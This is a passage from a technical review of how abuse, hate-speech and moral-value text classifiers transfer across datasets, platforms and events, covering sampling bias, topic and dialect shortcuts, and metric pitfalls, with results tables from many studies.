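The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data lost between 19 and 28 points of macro F1 when tested on other datasets. It scored 60.9 on the Founta tweets, only about 15 points above the score of about 46 that a program would get by calling every tweet harmless. Yin and Zubiaga report similar losses in studies that test abuse classifiers on a different dataset, where macro F1 most often drops by 20 to 40 points.

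Classifiers trained on the three datasets that began with random samples transfer well to one another's test data, with an average score of 77, compared with 86 on their own. Classifiers trained on the three focused datasets average 58 on one another's test data and 74 on their own. This fits the claim that focused sampling teaches a classifier the wrong thing. The Kumar data fits it less well, because the classifier trained on its Facebook posts scored 69.3 on the Wikipedia comments, almost the same as on its own test data.

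The comparison also can't isolate the effect of sampling. The focused datasets contain more implicit abuse, come partly from other platforms and use different definitions, and any of these could lower the scores.

### Sampling or source?

In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) tried to remove this ambiguity by varying the sampling within a single source. They used two large collections, the Wikipedia comments from the table above and 1.8 million posts from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each, they drew three random samples of 20,000 posts and three of the same size using a list of contentious words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They also drew samples of Civil Comments posts that mention "Trump". They trained and tested a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, within each sample.

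The table gives their averages. The macro F1 in the last column is the mean of the F1 scores they report for abusive and harmless posts.

| Source | Sample | Abusive posts | F1 on abusive posts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | Contentious topics | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | Contentious topics | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |
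| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 | 66.3 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling. They put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which is far too low for the abusive posts, where sampling by topic lowered F1 by almost 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Their conclusion still holds, because sampling by topic lowered macro F1 by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments, whereas moving from Wikipedia to Civil Comments lowered it by about 16 points for random samples and 13 for topical ones.

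Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on how Wiegand and colleagues had measured explicit abuse, which was with a list of 2,989 supposedly abusive words. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, 77% of the harmless ones contained at least one word from the list. The list had been expanded from a shorter one of 551 words. When three native speakers checked the shorter list, they rejected words such as "aloof" and "gossip", and only 151 remained. The shares of explicit abuse in the first table are therefore rough, and so is the pattern that made the Waseem and Hovy score look suspicious.

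However, the reply doesn't weaken the main evidence about that dataset. Razo and Kübler measured how hard each sample is for a classifier trained on similar posts, not whether the classifier learned the topic. Relying on topic raises a classifier's score on such a test. They didn't test their classifiers on posts about other subjects, though they planned to train and test on differently sampled data later.

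Their samples were also unlikely to contain a strong shortcut. A search for "Trump" returns both abusive and harmless posts, and because every post in the sample mentions him, his name can't help a classifier tell them apart. The Waseem and Hovy data contained shortcuts because it combined several searches whose results differed in how often they were abusive.

### Wikipedia business as a sign of harmlessness

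A classifier can also learn to treat a topic as a sign that text is harmless, even when the dataset began with a random sample. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) examined a version of the Wikipedia data with about 160,000 comments from the pages where editors discuss articles. Readers had labelled 15,362 of them as toxic.

The researchers ran a topic model on the comments. A topic model is a program that uses no labels and finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced 20 topics, and the researchers assigned each comment to its most probable one. They then read the top ten words of each topic and sorted the topics into three categories.

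- General topics, with top words such as "think" and "life", cover 26% of the comments and nearly half of the toxic ones.
- Topics with swear words or words for groups that often face abuse cover 20% of the comments and about a third of the toxic ones.
- Wikipedia business, such as editing, sources and copyright, covers 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

These figures imply that about 3% of the comments on Wikipedia business are toxic, compared with about 17% of the rest. In one topic, whose top words include "page", "edit" and "article", 0.4% of comments are toxic.

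To see whether this mattered, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT-based classifiers and tested them on tweets. The harmless tweets came from the Founta dataset, and the abusive ones came from both that dataset and Waseem and Hovy's. When they trained a classifier only on comments about Wikipedia business, it labelled many harmless tweets as toxic. It had learned to associate harmless text with editing Wikipedia, which tweets rarely discuss.

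They then took the full training set and removed either the harmless comments about Wikipedia business or all comments about it. The table gives the percentage of each type of tweet that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Test tweets | Full training set | Without harmless Wikipedia business | Without any Wikipedia business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
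| Sexist (Waseem) | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96 | 97 | 97 |

Removing harmless comments also changes the balance of the training set, which alone could make a classifier flag more. The researchers tested this by removing harmless comments at random. The classifier then caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets, whereas removing comments about Wikipedia business had led it to catch more abuse and flag fewer harmless tweets. Tripling the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments while keeping the balance constant made no difference.

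Removing all comments about Wikipedia business is the more practical option because it requires no labels, so researchers could do it before paying annotators. Although this removed over half of the training data, macro F1 on Wikipedia itself stayed at 0.89.

The gains on Twitter are small, though, and detection of racist tweets got worse when all the comments about Wikipedia's own affairs were removed. Even the best version missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Topic explains only part of that failure. The people who labeled the Wikipedia comments were looking for rudeness that might drive someone out of a discussion, which is different from sexism, and most of the sexist test tweets came from two accounts.

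### Dialect and swearing

Random sampling also doesn't prevent a classifier from confusing abuse with a dialect. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) fitted a 30-topic model to 75,023 tweets from the Founta data and used a language model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English, which many Black Americans use.

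Only two of the topics were strongly associated with abuse. Both consisted largely of swearing, and one was also closely associated with African-American English. If a tweet labelled abusive had an 80% chance of being in that dialect, the researchers expected more than half of its content to come from this second topic. Typical tweets in the topic included casual remarks that were probably not meant to hurt anyone, such as a complaint about being in Mississippi. By contrast, a topic about the Syrian war and other conflicts was about equally common in abusive and harmless tweets.

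This "topic" is more a vocabulary than a subject, but it can mislead a classifier in the same way that football can. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber had already measured the consequences by training a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and running it on tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 17.8% of the first group's tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the second group's. The one trained on the 2017 dataset by Davidson and others labelled 17.3% and 6.5% offensive, and the one trained on the Waseem and Hovy data labelled 8.3% and 4.8% sexist.

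Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in how abusive the tweets were. To reduce this effect, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same swear word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. But among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier still labelled 7.4% of the first group's tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the second group's.

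Keyword searches are one likely cause. Some terms in the hate-speech lexicon behind the 2017 dataset are common in African-American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Annotators can add to the problem if they mistake dialect for hostility. Davidson and Bhattacharya caution that their dialect estimates may depend on the same words that influenced the labels.

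Yin and Zubiaga distinguish keyword intensity, which is how often a dataset's posts contain slurs or swear words, from keyword dependence, which is how strongly those words are associated with the label. Of their three datasets, the Founta data has the strongest dependence. About 83% of its posts with a listed slur or swear word are labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 8% of those without one.

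Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each of three datasets. All three classifiers tended to miss abuse that contained no listed word, and the Founta classifier was the most likely to flag harmless swearing. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this partly to the labelling, since the Founta annotators worked from brief definitions, while the annotators of the 2017 dataset were told not to judge by words alone.

Swearing accompanies abuse on both Wikipedia and Twitter, so a classifier that mostly detects swearing will transfer well between them. This could explain some of the good results for near-random sampling. Yin and Zubiaga similarly note that overall F1 can hide failures on implicit abuse when most of the abuse in a test set is explicit. The Founta data avoids the football problem, and classifiers trained on it score highly on other datasets, but those scores don't show that the classifiers recognise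 abuse without swear words.

### Hate-speech detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger models lose less performance when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained models on one hate-speech dataset at a time and tested them on four others. The table compares BERT (roughly 100 million parameters) with Gemma 3 27B (27 billion). The scores are AUC, which doesn't depend on how common hate is in the test data.

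| Trained on | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

BERT loses 0.16 on average and Gemma loses 0.05. The loss also depends on the training data. Both models lose least after training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three sets. Gemma loses most after training on Stormfront, which comes from a single white supremacist forum.

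Using a large model does not reliably prevent a drop in score on other datasets either. The score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HateXplain fell from 0.924 to 0.658, although the same model trained on Measuring Hate Speech lost almost nothing. Girón and colleagues also had a language model answer ten questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and trained a small decision tree on the answers. The tree usually scored lower on the original dataset but held up better on others.

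Off-the-shelf detectors still perform very differently from one test set to another. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on four datasets. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 85.3 on hate speech written by language models but 55.5 on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. A version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, ranged from 90.8 to 68.8. Detoxify varied less, from 75.4 to 63.5, but never did especially well. *HateBench* (2025) likewise reports that a version of Detoxify trained only on Wikipedia comments did markedly worse on other datasets.

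Topic is only one possible reason for these differences. Measuring Hate Speech scores posts on a continuous scale, so researchers must choose the score above which a post counts as hate, and that choice affects F1. The mix of labels also matters. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) identifies it as the decisive factor in how well classifiers transfer between English, French and Arabic, in test sets where only 12% to 27% of posts are harmless.

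Some recent evidence points to topic directly. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), larger models again did better on unfamiliar datasets. But sorting the errors by topic showed that the classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate, and to miss hate in discussions of the American right. It gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41 and "Muslims are stupid" 0.68. Hate speech by definition targets a group, which justifies part of that difference but not the errors on harmless tweets.

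In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared how well hate speech detectors did on academic datasets and on randomly drawn tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Much of that drop reflects the rarity of hate speech in the random tweets, because random guessing has an average precision close to the base rate, which was 0.7% for these tweets.

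*HateDay* also compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets actually targeted, for each of 12 languages and countries. Political hate, for instance, was more common on Twitter than in the datasets in two thirds of the cases. The best detector did better where the datasets and tweets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled posts available for training. The correlation is rough, because there were only 12 cases and some had few hateful tweets, but it suggests that covering the groups that are actually targeted matters more than labelling more posts about the usual ones.

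## Do classifiers of moral values work on new events?

Researchers can test classifiers of moral values on new events with fewer confounding differences than abuse detectors, because abuse datasets differ in their platforms and definitions as well as their topics. All seven subsets of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus come from Twitter, and one team labelled them with the same ten virtues and vices, although it collected them in different ways. In these tests, classifiers usually do worse on an event they haven't seen, but still better than a program that ignores the text. It is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from topic shortcuts.

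### How much the labels differ between events

The table shows how many tweets in each subset have each label, according to Liscio and colleagues. A tweet can have several labels. The subsets contain between 4,424 and 5,593 tweets, so the counts are roughly comparable. The columns are ordered from most nonmoral tweets to fewest.

| Label | Hate speech | Baltimore | Election | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | #MeToo | Sandy |
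|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 9 | 171 | 398 | 456 | 321 | 206 | 992 |
| Harm | 138 | 244 | 588 | 735 | 1,037 | 433 | 793 |
| Fairness | 4 | 133 | 560 | 515 | 522 | 391 | 179 |
| Cheating | 62 | 519 | 620 | 505 | 876 | 685 | 459 |
| Loyalty | 41 | 373 | 207 | 244 | 523 | 322 | 415 |
| Betrayal | 41 | 621 | 128 | 40 | 169 | 366 | 146 |
| Authority | 20 | 17 | 169 | 244 | 276 | 415 | 443 |
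| Subversion | 7 | 257 | 165 | 91 | 303 | 874 | 451 |
| Purity | 5 | 40 | 409 | 81 | 108 | 173 | 56 |
| Degradation | 67 | 28 | 138 | 122 | 186 | 941 | 91 |
| Nonmoral | 4,509 | 3,826 | 2,501 | 1,744 | 1,583 | 1,565 | 1,313 |

The betrayal label appears on 621 Baltimore tweets (about 11%) but only 40 All Lives Matter tweets (1%). A #MeToo tweet is about 40 times as likely as a Baltimore tweet to have the degradation label. A classifier that could identify the event would therefore have a lot of information about a tweet's likely labels, even without using what the tweet expresses.

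Even subsets on related subjects can differ in how often each moral value appears. The All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets are about the same issue, and fairness is about equally common in both, but betrayal and subversion are roughly three times as common in the Black Lives Matter tweets. The balance between virtues and vices also varies between subsets. *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (Huang, Wormley and Cohen, 2022) reports slightly more virtues than vices in the storm tweets, but four vices for every virtue in the hate-speech subset.

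### Training on six events and testing on the seventh

Liscio and colleagues trained BERT on six subsets and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained BERT on 90% of the held-out subset and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this with ten different splits. The table gives both results and the micro F1 of a program that labels every tweet nonmoral.

| Tested on | Always "nonmoral", micro F1 | Trained on other six, micro F1 | Trained on same event, micro F1 | Trained on other six, macro F1 | Trained on same event, macro F1 |
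|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 37.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| Baltimore | 64.8 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 29.2 | 23.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | 28.3 | 76.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.2 | 83.9 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Election | 44.5 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| #MeToo | 27.9 | 54.3 | 59.4 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Sandy | 26.4 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| Average | 46.0 | 64.8 | 73.1 | 45.1 | 46.7 |

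The classifier's micro F1 falls by about 8 points on average when the event is new. It still scores 19 points more than the program that always answers "nonmoral", so some of what it learned transfers. However, it does worse than that program on two subsets, scoring 83.9 against 92.2 on the hate-speech tweets and 63.2 against 64.8 on the Baltimore tweets. Both subsets have far more nonmoral tweets than the others, so a classifier trained on other subsets labels too many tweets as moral.

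The loss is largest on the Hurricane Sandy tweets, at 16 points, and smallest on the All Lives Matter tweets, at 4. Sandy is the only natural disaster in the corpus, whereas All Lives Matter is closely related to another subset, Black Lives Matter. BERT trained on the Black Lives Matter tweets alone scored 64.1 on All Lives Matter, slightly more than BERT trained on all six other subsets. The average loss may therefore understate the loss on a subject unlike anything in the training data.

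### Why the two averages disagree

Macro F1 seems to barely drop on a new event, averaging 45.1 compared with 46.7 on a familiar one. On three of the seven subsets, the classifier that had never seen the event did better.

The two averages differ because micro F1 depends heavily on the nonmoral label, which is the most common one in every subset. Only a classifier trained on the same event can learn how often that label occurs there. Macro F1 gives "authority" as much weight as "nonmoral", even in Baltimore, where only 17 tweets have the authority label. A classifier trained on Baltimore has about 15 of these to learn from, while the other six subsets contain 1,567, which makes up for the difference in subject.

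The macro comparison is therefore between a small amount of well-matched data and a much larger amount of poorly matched data. Keeping the other six subsets in both conditions better shows the effect of leaving the event out of the training set. Liscio and colleagues also made this comparison possible by training BERT on all seven subsets. Adding the event raised average micro F1 from 64.8 to 73.5 and macro F1 from 45.1 to 53.3. By this comparison, both scores are 8 or 9 points lower when the event is new.

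Training on a single event gives much worse results. Classifiers trained this way averaged 53.3 micro F1 and 30.7 macro F1 on the other six events, compared with 45.9 and 5.9 for always answering "nonmoral". The choice of training event made a large difference. BERT scored 62.6 micro F1 on the other events when trained on Black Lives Matter, but only 38.8 when trained on the hate-speech subset, the same as always answering "nonmoral".

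Training on more events does not always help, though. For each held-out subset, the researchers also trained on only three of the other six, chosen because they had done well in earlier tests. The averages, 65.0 and 45.2, were almost the same as with all six. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller set, because the researchers chose it using results on the held-out subset.

### How serious the mistakes are

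The F1 score counts every departure from the majority vote as equally wrong, but readers often disagree about moral content. Liscio and colleagues therefore checked how many of a tweet's original readers had agreed with the classifier when it made a mistake. When BERT had trained on the same event, 20% of its mistakes matched no reader's judgment. On a new event, it made more mistakes and 40% of them matched no reader's judgment, though at least one reader had agreed with it in the rest.

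BERT's most common mistake was to miss moral content altogether. This accounted for 35% of its mistakes after training on six events and 42% after training on one. Confusing a virtue with its opposing vice, such as care with harm, accounted for less than 3% in both cases.

### A few hundred tweets from the new event

Labelling a small sample from the new event recovers most of the loss. Liscio and colleagues trained BERT on six subsets, then continued training on 10% of the seventh, about 440 to 560 tweets. This raised micro F1 by 7 points and macro F1 by 6, compared with using no tweets from the new event. The classifier did about as well as one trained only on 90% of the new event's tweets. This result supports the advice of Hoover's team to label some tweets on any new subject. With three readers per tweet, labelling a sample of this size would take about 1,500 readings.

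The extra training makes the classifier worse on the earlier events, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. After training on a tenth of the new subset, BERT lost 4 points of micro F1 and 7 of macro F1 on the original six. After training on nine tenths, it lost 7 and 11 points. This matters little to someone who studies one event at a time, but a researcher comparing events would need a single classifier that works on all of them.

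### Classifiers that use only words

Losses can be much larger for simpler classifiers. Huang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in each subset, then tested it on the others. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the five subsets they used, with same-event scores in bold.

| Trained on | All Lives Matter | Baltimore | Black Lives Matter | Election | Sandy |
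|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | **0.49** | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Baltimore | 0.30 | **0.68** | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.54 | 0.41 | **0.77** | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Election | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.41 | **0.66** | 0.25 |
| Sandy | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.41** |

The F1 score of the classifier trained on Baltimore tweets fell from 0.68 on its own event to 0.23 on the storm. It did better on the election, scoring 0.59, although the election has little to do with the protests. Nonmoral tweets are very common in both the Baltimore and election subsets. The classifier trained on the storm, where they are much rarer, scored only 0.02 on Baltimore. These results suggest that much of the variation comes from how often each label occurs rather than from the wording of moral claims. Huang and colleagues do not state whether they used micro or macro F1, which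 makes this harder to confirm.

They also ranked the words most informative about the moral labels in each subset. The top four for Baltimore were "freddiegray", "baltimore", "baltimoreriots" and "baltimoreuprising". The top four for Hurricane Sandy included "sandy", "hurricanesandy" and "hurricane". None of these words expresses a moral value by itself, though the choice between "riots" and "uprising" might. The Baltimore list fits the concern that a classifier could do well on these citywide tweets by separating tweets about the protest from everyday chat. However, like the rankings of words in abuse datasets, it shows only which words a classifier could use.

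### Giving more weight to similar tweets

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with instance weighting, which gives some training tweets more influence than others. A second network estimates the probability, *w*, that a tweet came from the new event. During training, the classifier's error on each tweet is multiplied by this number:

weighted error = *w* × *L*(*y*, *f*(*X*)),

where *X* is the tweet as the network represents it, *y* the correct label, *f*(*X*) the prediction and *L* the usual measure of error. A Black Lives Matter tweet with a *w* of 0.8 would count four times as much as an election tweet with a *w* of 0.2. The method needs tweets from the new event to estimate *w*, but it doesn't need their moral labels for this step. By contrast, *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) trains a model to make the source of a text harder to recognise.

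The gains over ordinary training on the other six events were small for BERT and larger for a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older type of network.

| New event | BERT | BERT with weighting | RNN | RNN with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Baltimore | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.828 | 0.864 | 0.711 | 0.816 |
| Hate speech | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
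| Election | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| #MeToo | 0.630 | 0.655 | 0.553 | 0.578 |
| Sandy | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.526 | 0.570 |

For BERT, F1 rose by between 0.005 and 0.036. The paper reports improvements of up to 12.1%, but this is a relative gain, averaged over both kinds of network, and it includes the improvement over classifiers trained on the same event. Surprisingly, BERT trained on the same event scored lower on every subset than BERT trained on the other six, the reverse of the micro F1 results from Liscio and colleagues. A shortage of training data may explain this. Huang and colleagues describe setting aside 80% of each target event for testing, which would leave at most 20% for training, whereas Liscio and colleagues trained on 90%.

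Huang and colleagues also labelled 500 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject nobody had in mind when the original corpus was built. BERT trained on the seven older subsets scored 0.790 on these tweets, or 0.805 with weighting. These scores are encouraging, but the test was small and 56% of the labels were nonmoral. The labelling process also differed from that of the original corpus, since one psychologist labelled the tweets and a second checked them.

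### Two slips in the analysis of similarity

Instance weighting assumes that events with similar language also have similar moral labels. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing how much pairs of events differed in topic with how much they differed in labels. The correlation was 0.165 (p = 0.488), so one at least this large would arise almost half the time if there were no relationship. They nevertheless conclude that the two have "a strong correlation". Their data don't support that conclusion or the assumption behind the method, although the method might still help for other reasons.

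The paper's comparison of events also seems to contain a mistake. It includes a table of cosine similarities, where 1 means that two events have the same mix of labels and 0 means that they have no labels in common. The table gives 0.021 for All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, but the label percentages in the same paper give a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Apart from the 1s on its diagonal, the table probably contains distances, which are 1 minus the similarity.

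If so, the hate-speech subset is the most different from the others, and Huang and colleagues read the table backwards. They describe the subset as relatively similar to the others and use this to explain why weighting helped so little there. A simpler explanation for the small gain is that BERT already scored 0.949 on this subset, where nearly every tweet is nonmoral.

### From Twitter to Reddit

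A change of platform can make a classifier miss almost all moral content. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and a smaller version of it on the Twitter corpus and tested them on the Reddit corpus, then did the reverse. The five labels were authority, care, fairness, loyalty and nonmoral. The table shows BERT's results on Reddit comments.

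| Label | Recall, trained on Reddit | Recall, trained on Twitter | Precision, trained on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Care | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Loyalty | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Nonmoral | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The classifier trained on Twitter found about 1% of the Reddit comments that expressed authority (95% interval: 1% to 2%). It labelled nearly everything nonmoral. Its micro F1 was still 0.624 because most of the comments are nonmoral, so someone who looked only at micro F1 could miss the failure.

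Naranbat and colleagues conclude that transfer is much worse from Twitter to Reddit than from Reddit to Twitter, with the smaller model losing 14.9 points of micro F1 in the first direction and 1.5 in the second. But each loss compares scores on two different test sets, and Reddit is the harder one, at least for models trained on the platform they are tested on. When scores are compared on the same test set, the larger loss is from Reddit to Twitter. On Reddit, the smaller model scored 0.687 when trained on Reddit and 0.623 when trained on Twitter, a loss of about 6 points. On Twitter, it scored 0.772 when trained on Twitter and 0.672 when trained on Reddit, a loss of 10 points. Still, recall collapsed only for the classifiers trained on Twitter, since those trained on Reddit found between 21% and 45% of the tweets with each of the four moral labels.

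Differences in the labels may explain part of that collapse. In the Reddit corpus, as Trager and colleagues describe it, each label covers both a virtue and its vice, so a comment that condemns cruelty and one that praises kindness both count as care. The Twitter corpus has separate labels for care and harm, and Naranbat and colleagues dropped the harm label along with the other vices. Their Twitter classifier therefore learned to recognise kindness as care, but not complaints about cruelty. On Reddit, it would miss such complaints even if it had learned no topic shortcuts.

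The study also proposes a measure of a classifier's consistency across the two platforms, based on how often it assigns each label. Loyalty has the best score, at 0.96 out of 1, although BERT trained on Twitter found only 3% of the loyalty comments on Reddit. A classifier that rarely assigns a label on either platform can score well on this measure while missing most of the cases.

### Mformer and other kinds of text

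Training on more varied text seems to help. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the Twitter and Reddit corpora with sentences from news articles to make a dataset of 87,135 texts. They merged each virtue with its vice and trained a separate classifier for each of the five foundations. On further texts from the same three sources, Mformer had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the foundation.

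They then tested Mformer on four outside datasets without further training. One contains more than a hundred short descriptions by psychologists of moral violations, such as a politician using tax money to extend his home. Mformer's AUC on these ranged from 0.75 for loyalty to 0.95 for authority. The other datasets contain arguments from debate websites and "rules of thumb" about good behaviour.

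Fu and Rizoiu later compared Mformer with their own classifier, CHARM. CHARM uses a larger language model and also learns from phrases that people highlighted as evidence for a moral label. The table gives average AUC.

| Test data | Mformer | CHARM |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus (both trained on it) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Descriptions of moral violations | 0.81 | 0.89 |
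| Rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb based on chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The names of American protests or storms are unlikely to help a classifier with debate arguments or invented moral violations, so the good results there suggest that both classifiers learned something about moral language in general. *MoVa* (2025), which prompts a general language model instead of training on these corpora, did even better on the moral violations, with an AUC of 0.96. The result for Brazilian comments is weak evidence about the effect of topic, because the comments are in Portuguese and Mformer was trained mainly on English text. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the rules of thumb mainly to inconsistent labels. For example, one rule is to temper honesty with compassion, but it doesn't have the care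 label.

These results don't show how well Mformer would work on a new protest or disaster. It was trained on all seven Twitter subsets, and its score on that corpus comes from a random split. The outside datasets differ from the training data in genre, and many of their texts state a moral judgement outright. Tweets about a new event may be less explicit and contain many more names and slogans.

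A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will label the right number of texts. CHARM ranked the debate arguments about as well as the tweets in the Twitter corpus (AUC of 0.87 for both), but its labels were less accurate (F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.72). A cut-off that suits one dataset may be too high or too low for another, and F1 also tends to fall when a label is rarer.

### Does moral language itself change?

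People may express moral values differently when they discuss different subjects. If so, a classifier would be right to learn something specific to each event, and a drop in performance on a new event would not necessarily be a defect. Liscio and colleagues give the example of safety, which involves speed limits and seat belts in a discussion of driving but masks and social distancing in a discussion of COVID-19. They also suggest that "taxes" might be linked to authority on a libertarian blog and to community on a socialist one.

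Other studies give some support to this view. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) compared ways of predicting how people morally judge the people and things mentioned in tweets. A model that took the topic into account matched human judgements best. *MoralBERT* (2024) suggests that some moral foundations may be expressed differently in different domains.

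If this is right, supporters of a protest might use a word such as "defiance" as praise and opponents might use it as criticism. A classifier that gave the word the same weight everywhere would misclassify one group's use of it.

### Comparing events with Tomea

In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) developed Tomea, a method for examining these differences. It starts with seven BERT classifiers, one for each subset of the Twitter corpus, and uses SHAP to estimate how much each word contributes to each prediction. SHAP removes different combinations of words from a tweet and records how the predicted probability of a label changes. A word has a positive score if its presence makes the label more likely.

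Tomea combines word forms such as "riot" and "riots", then adds up these scores across all the tweets in a subset. This gives a ranked list of words for each moral label and event. Tomea then rescales each list to show how far each word's score is above or below the average. For example, "equality" has a high score for fairness in both All Lives Matter (21.9) and Black Lives Matter (27.7).

The scores of other words vary much more. "Treason" scores 2.6 for betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets but 24.6 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. "Embarrassing" has almost no effect on degradation in the storm tweets (−0.1) but a large one in the Baltimore tweets (27.2). High-scoring words for subversion include "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter, and "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter. Liscio and colleagues take this to mean that the All Lives Matter tweets present subversion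 as bad and the Black Lives Matter tweets encourage it.

These examples fit the idea that moral language varies, but they can mislead. Tomea adds up scores across tweets, so a word can rank higher in one event only because people used it more often there. Some lists also depend on very few tweets. Only 40 All Lives Matter tweets are labeled betrayal and only 28 Baltimore tweets are labeled degradation, so a handful could account for the results for "treason" and "embarrassing".

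To compare two events, Tomea takes the *n* words that appear in both lists for a label and calculates

*m* = ‖*a* − *b*‖ / *n*,

where *a* and *b* are the words' scores in the two events and ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. It then combines the ten distances, one for each virtue and vice, into an overall distance:

*d* = √(*m*₁² + … + *m*₁₀²).

The formula partly measures shared vocabulary. If the typical difference between two scores stays the same, the straight-line distance grows with √*n*, where *n* is the number of shared words, so dividing it by *n* gives a result that shrinks as *n* rises. Two events that share more words will therefore seem closer even if their moral scores for those words are no more similar. Liscio and colleagues chose this to favour events with a larger shared vocabulary, but a difference in topic can then show up as a difference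 in moral language.

Some of the results are plausible, such as the small distance between All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter (4.64 after multiplying by 100). Others are less plausible. The closest pair is the election and the hurricane (4.62), while Baltimore and Black Lives Matter, both about protests against police violence, are much further apart (6.23). Liscio and colleagues suggest that Baltimore has too few moral tweets to produce good word lists.

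### What the crowd study tested

Liscio and colleagues tested whether 159 people agreed with Tomea's comparisons. For each question, participants saw the ten most influential words for the same moral label in three events and judged whether the first event was more like the second or the third. Three people answered each of the 1,050 questions.

On average, people's answers correlated moderately with Tomea's distances (0.4), but the correlation varied widely between labels. It was 0.74 for fairness, 0.63 for betrayal and 0.57 for harm, but only 0.20 for authority and close to zero (−0.05) for purity.

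The participants judged lists of words that a classifier had used, without seeing the tweets. Their answers show whether Tomea's distances match a human impression of those lists, but not whether the people who wrote the tweets expressed fairness differently from one event to another. If a classifier had learned to use the names of events, its lists would differ between events, and participants would correctly judge them different, even if the tweets expressed fairness in the same way.

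Tomea's distances also predicted how well classifiers did on other events, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and macro F1. But these weren't tests on new events, because each classifier had trained on the other six subsets before its final training on the seventh. The relationship also didn't hold for Baltimore and the hate-speech subset, where greater distance went with slightly better scores.

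### Several causes of the same drop

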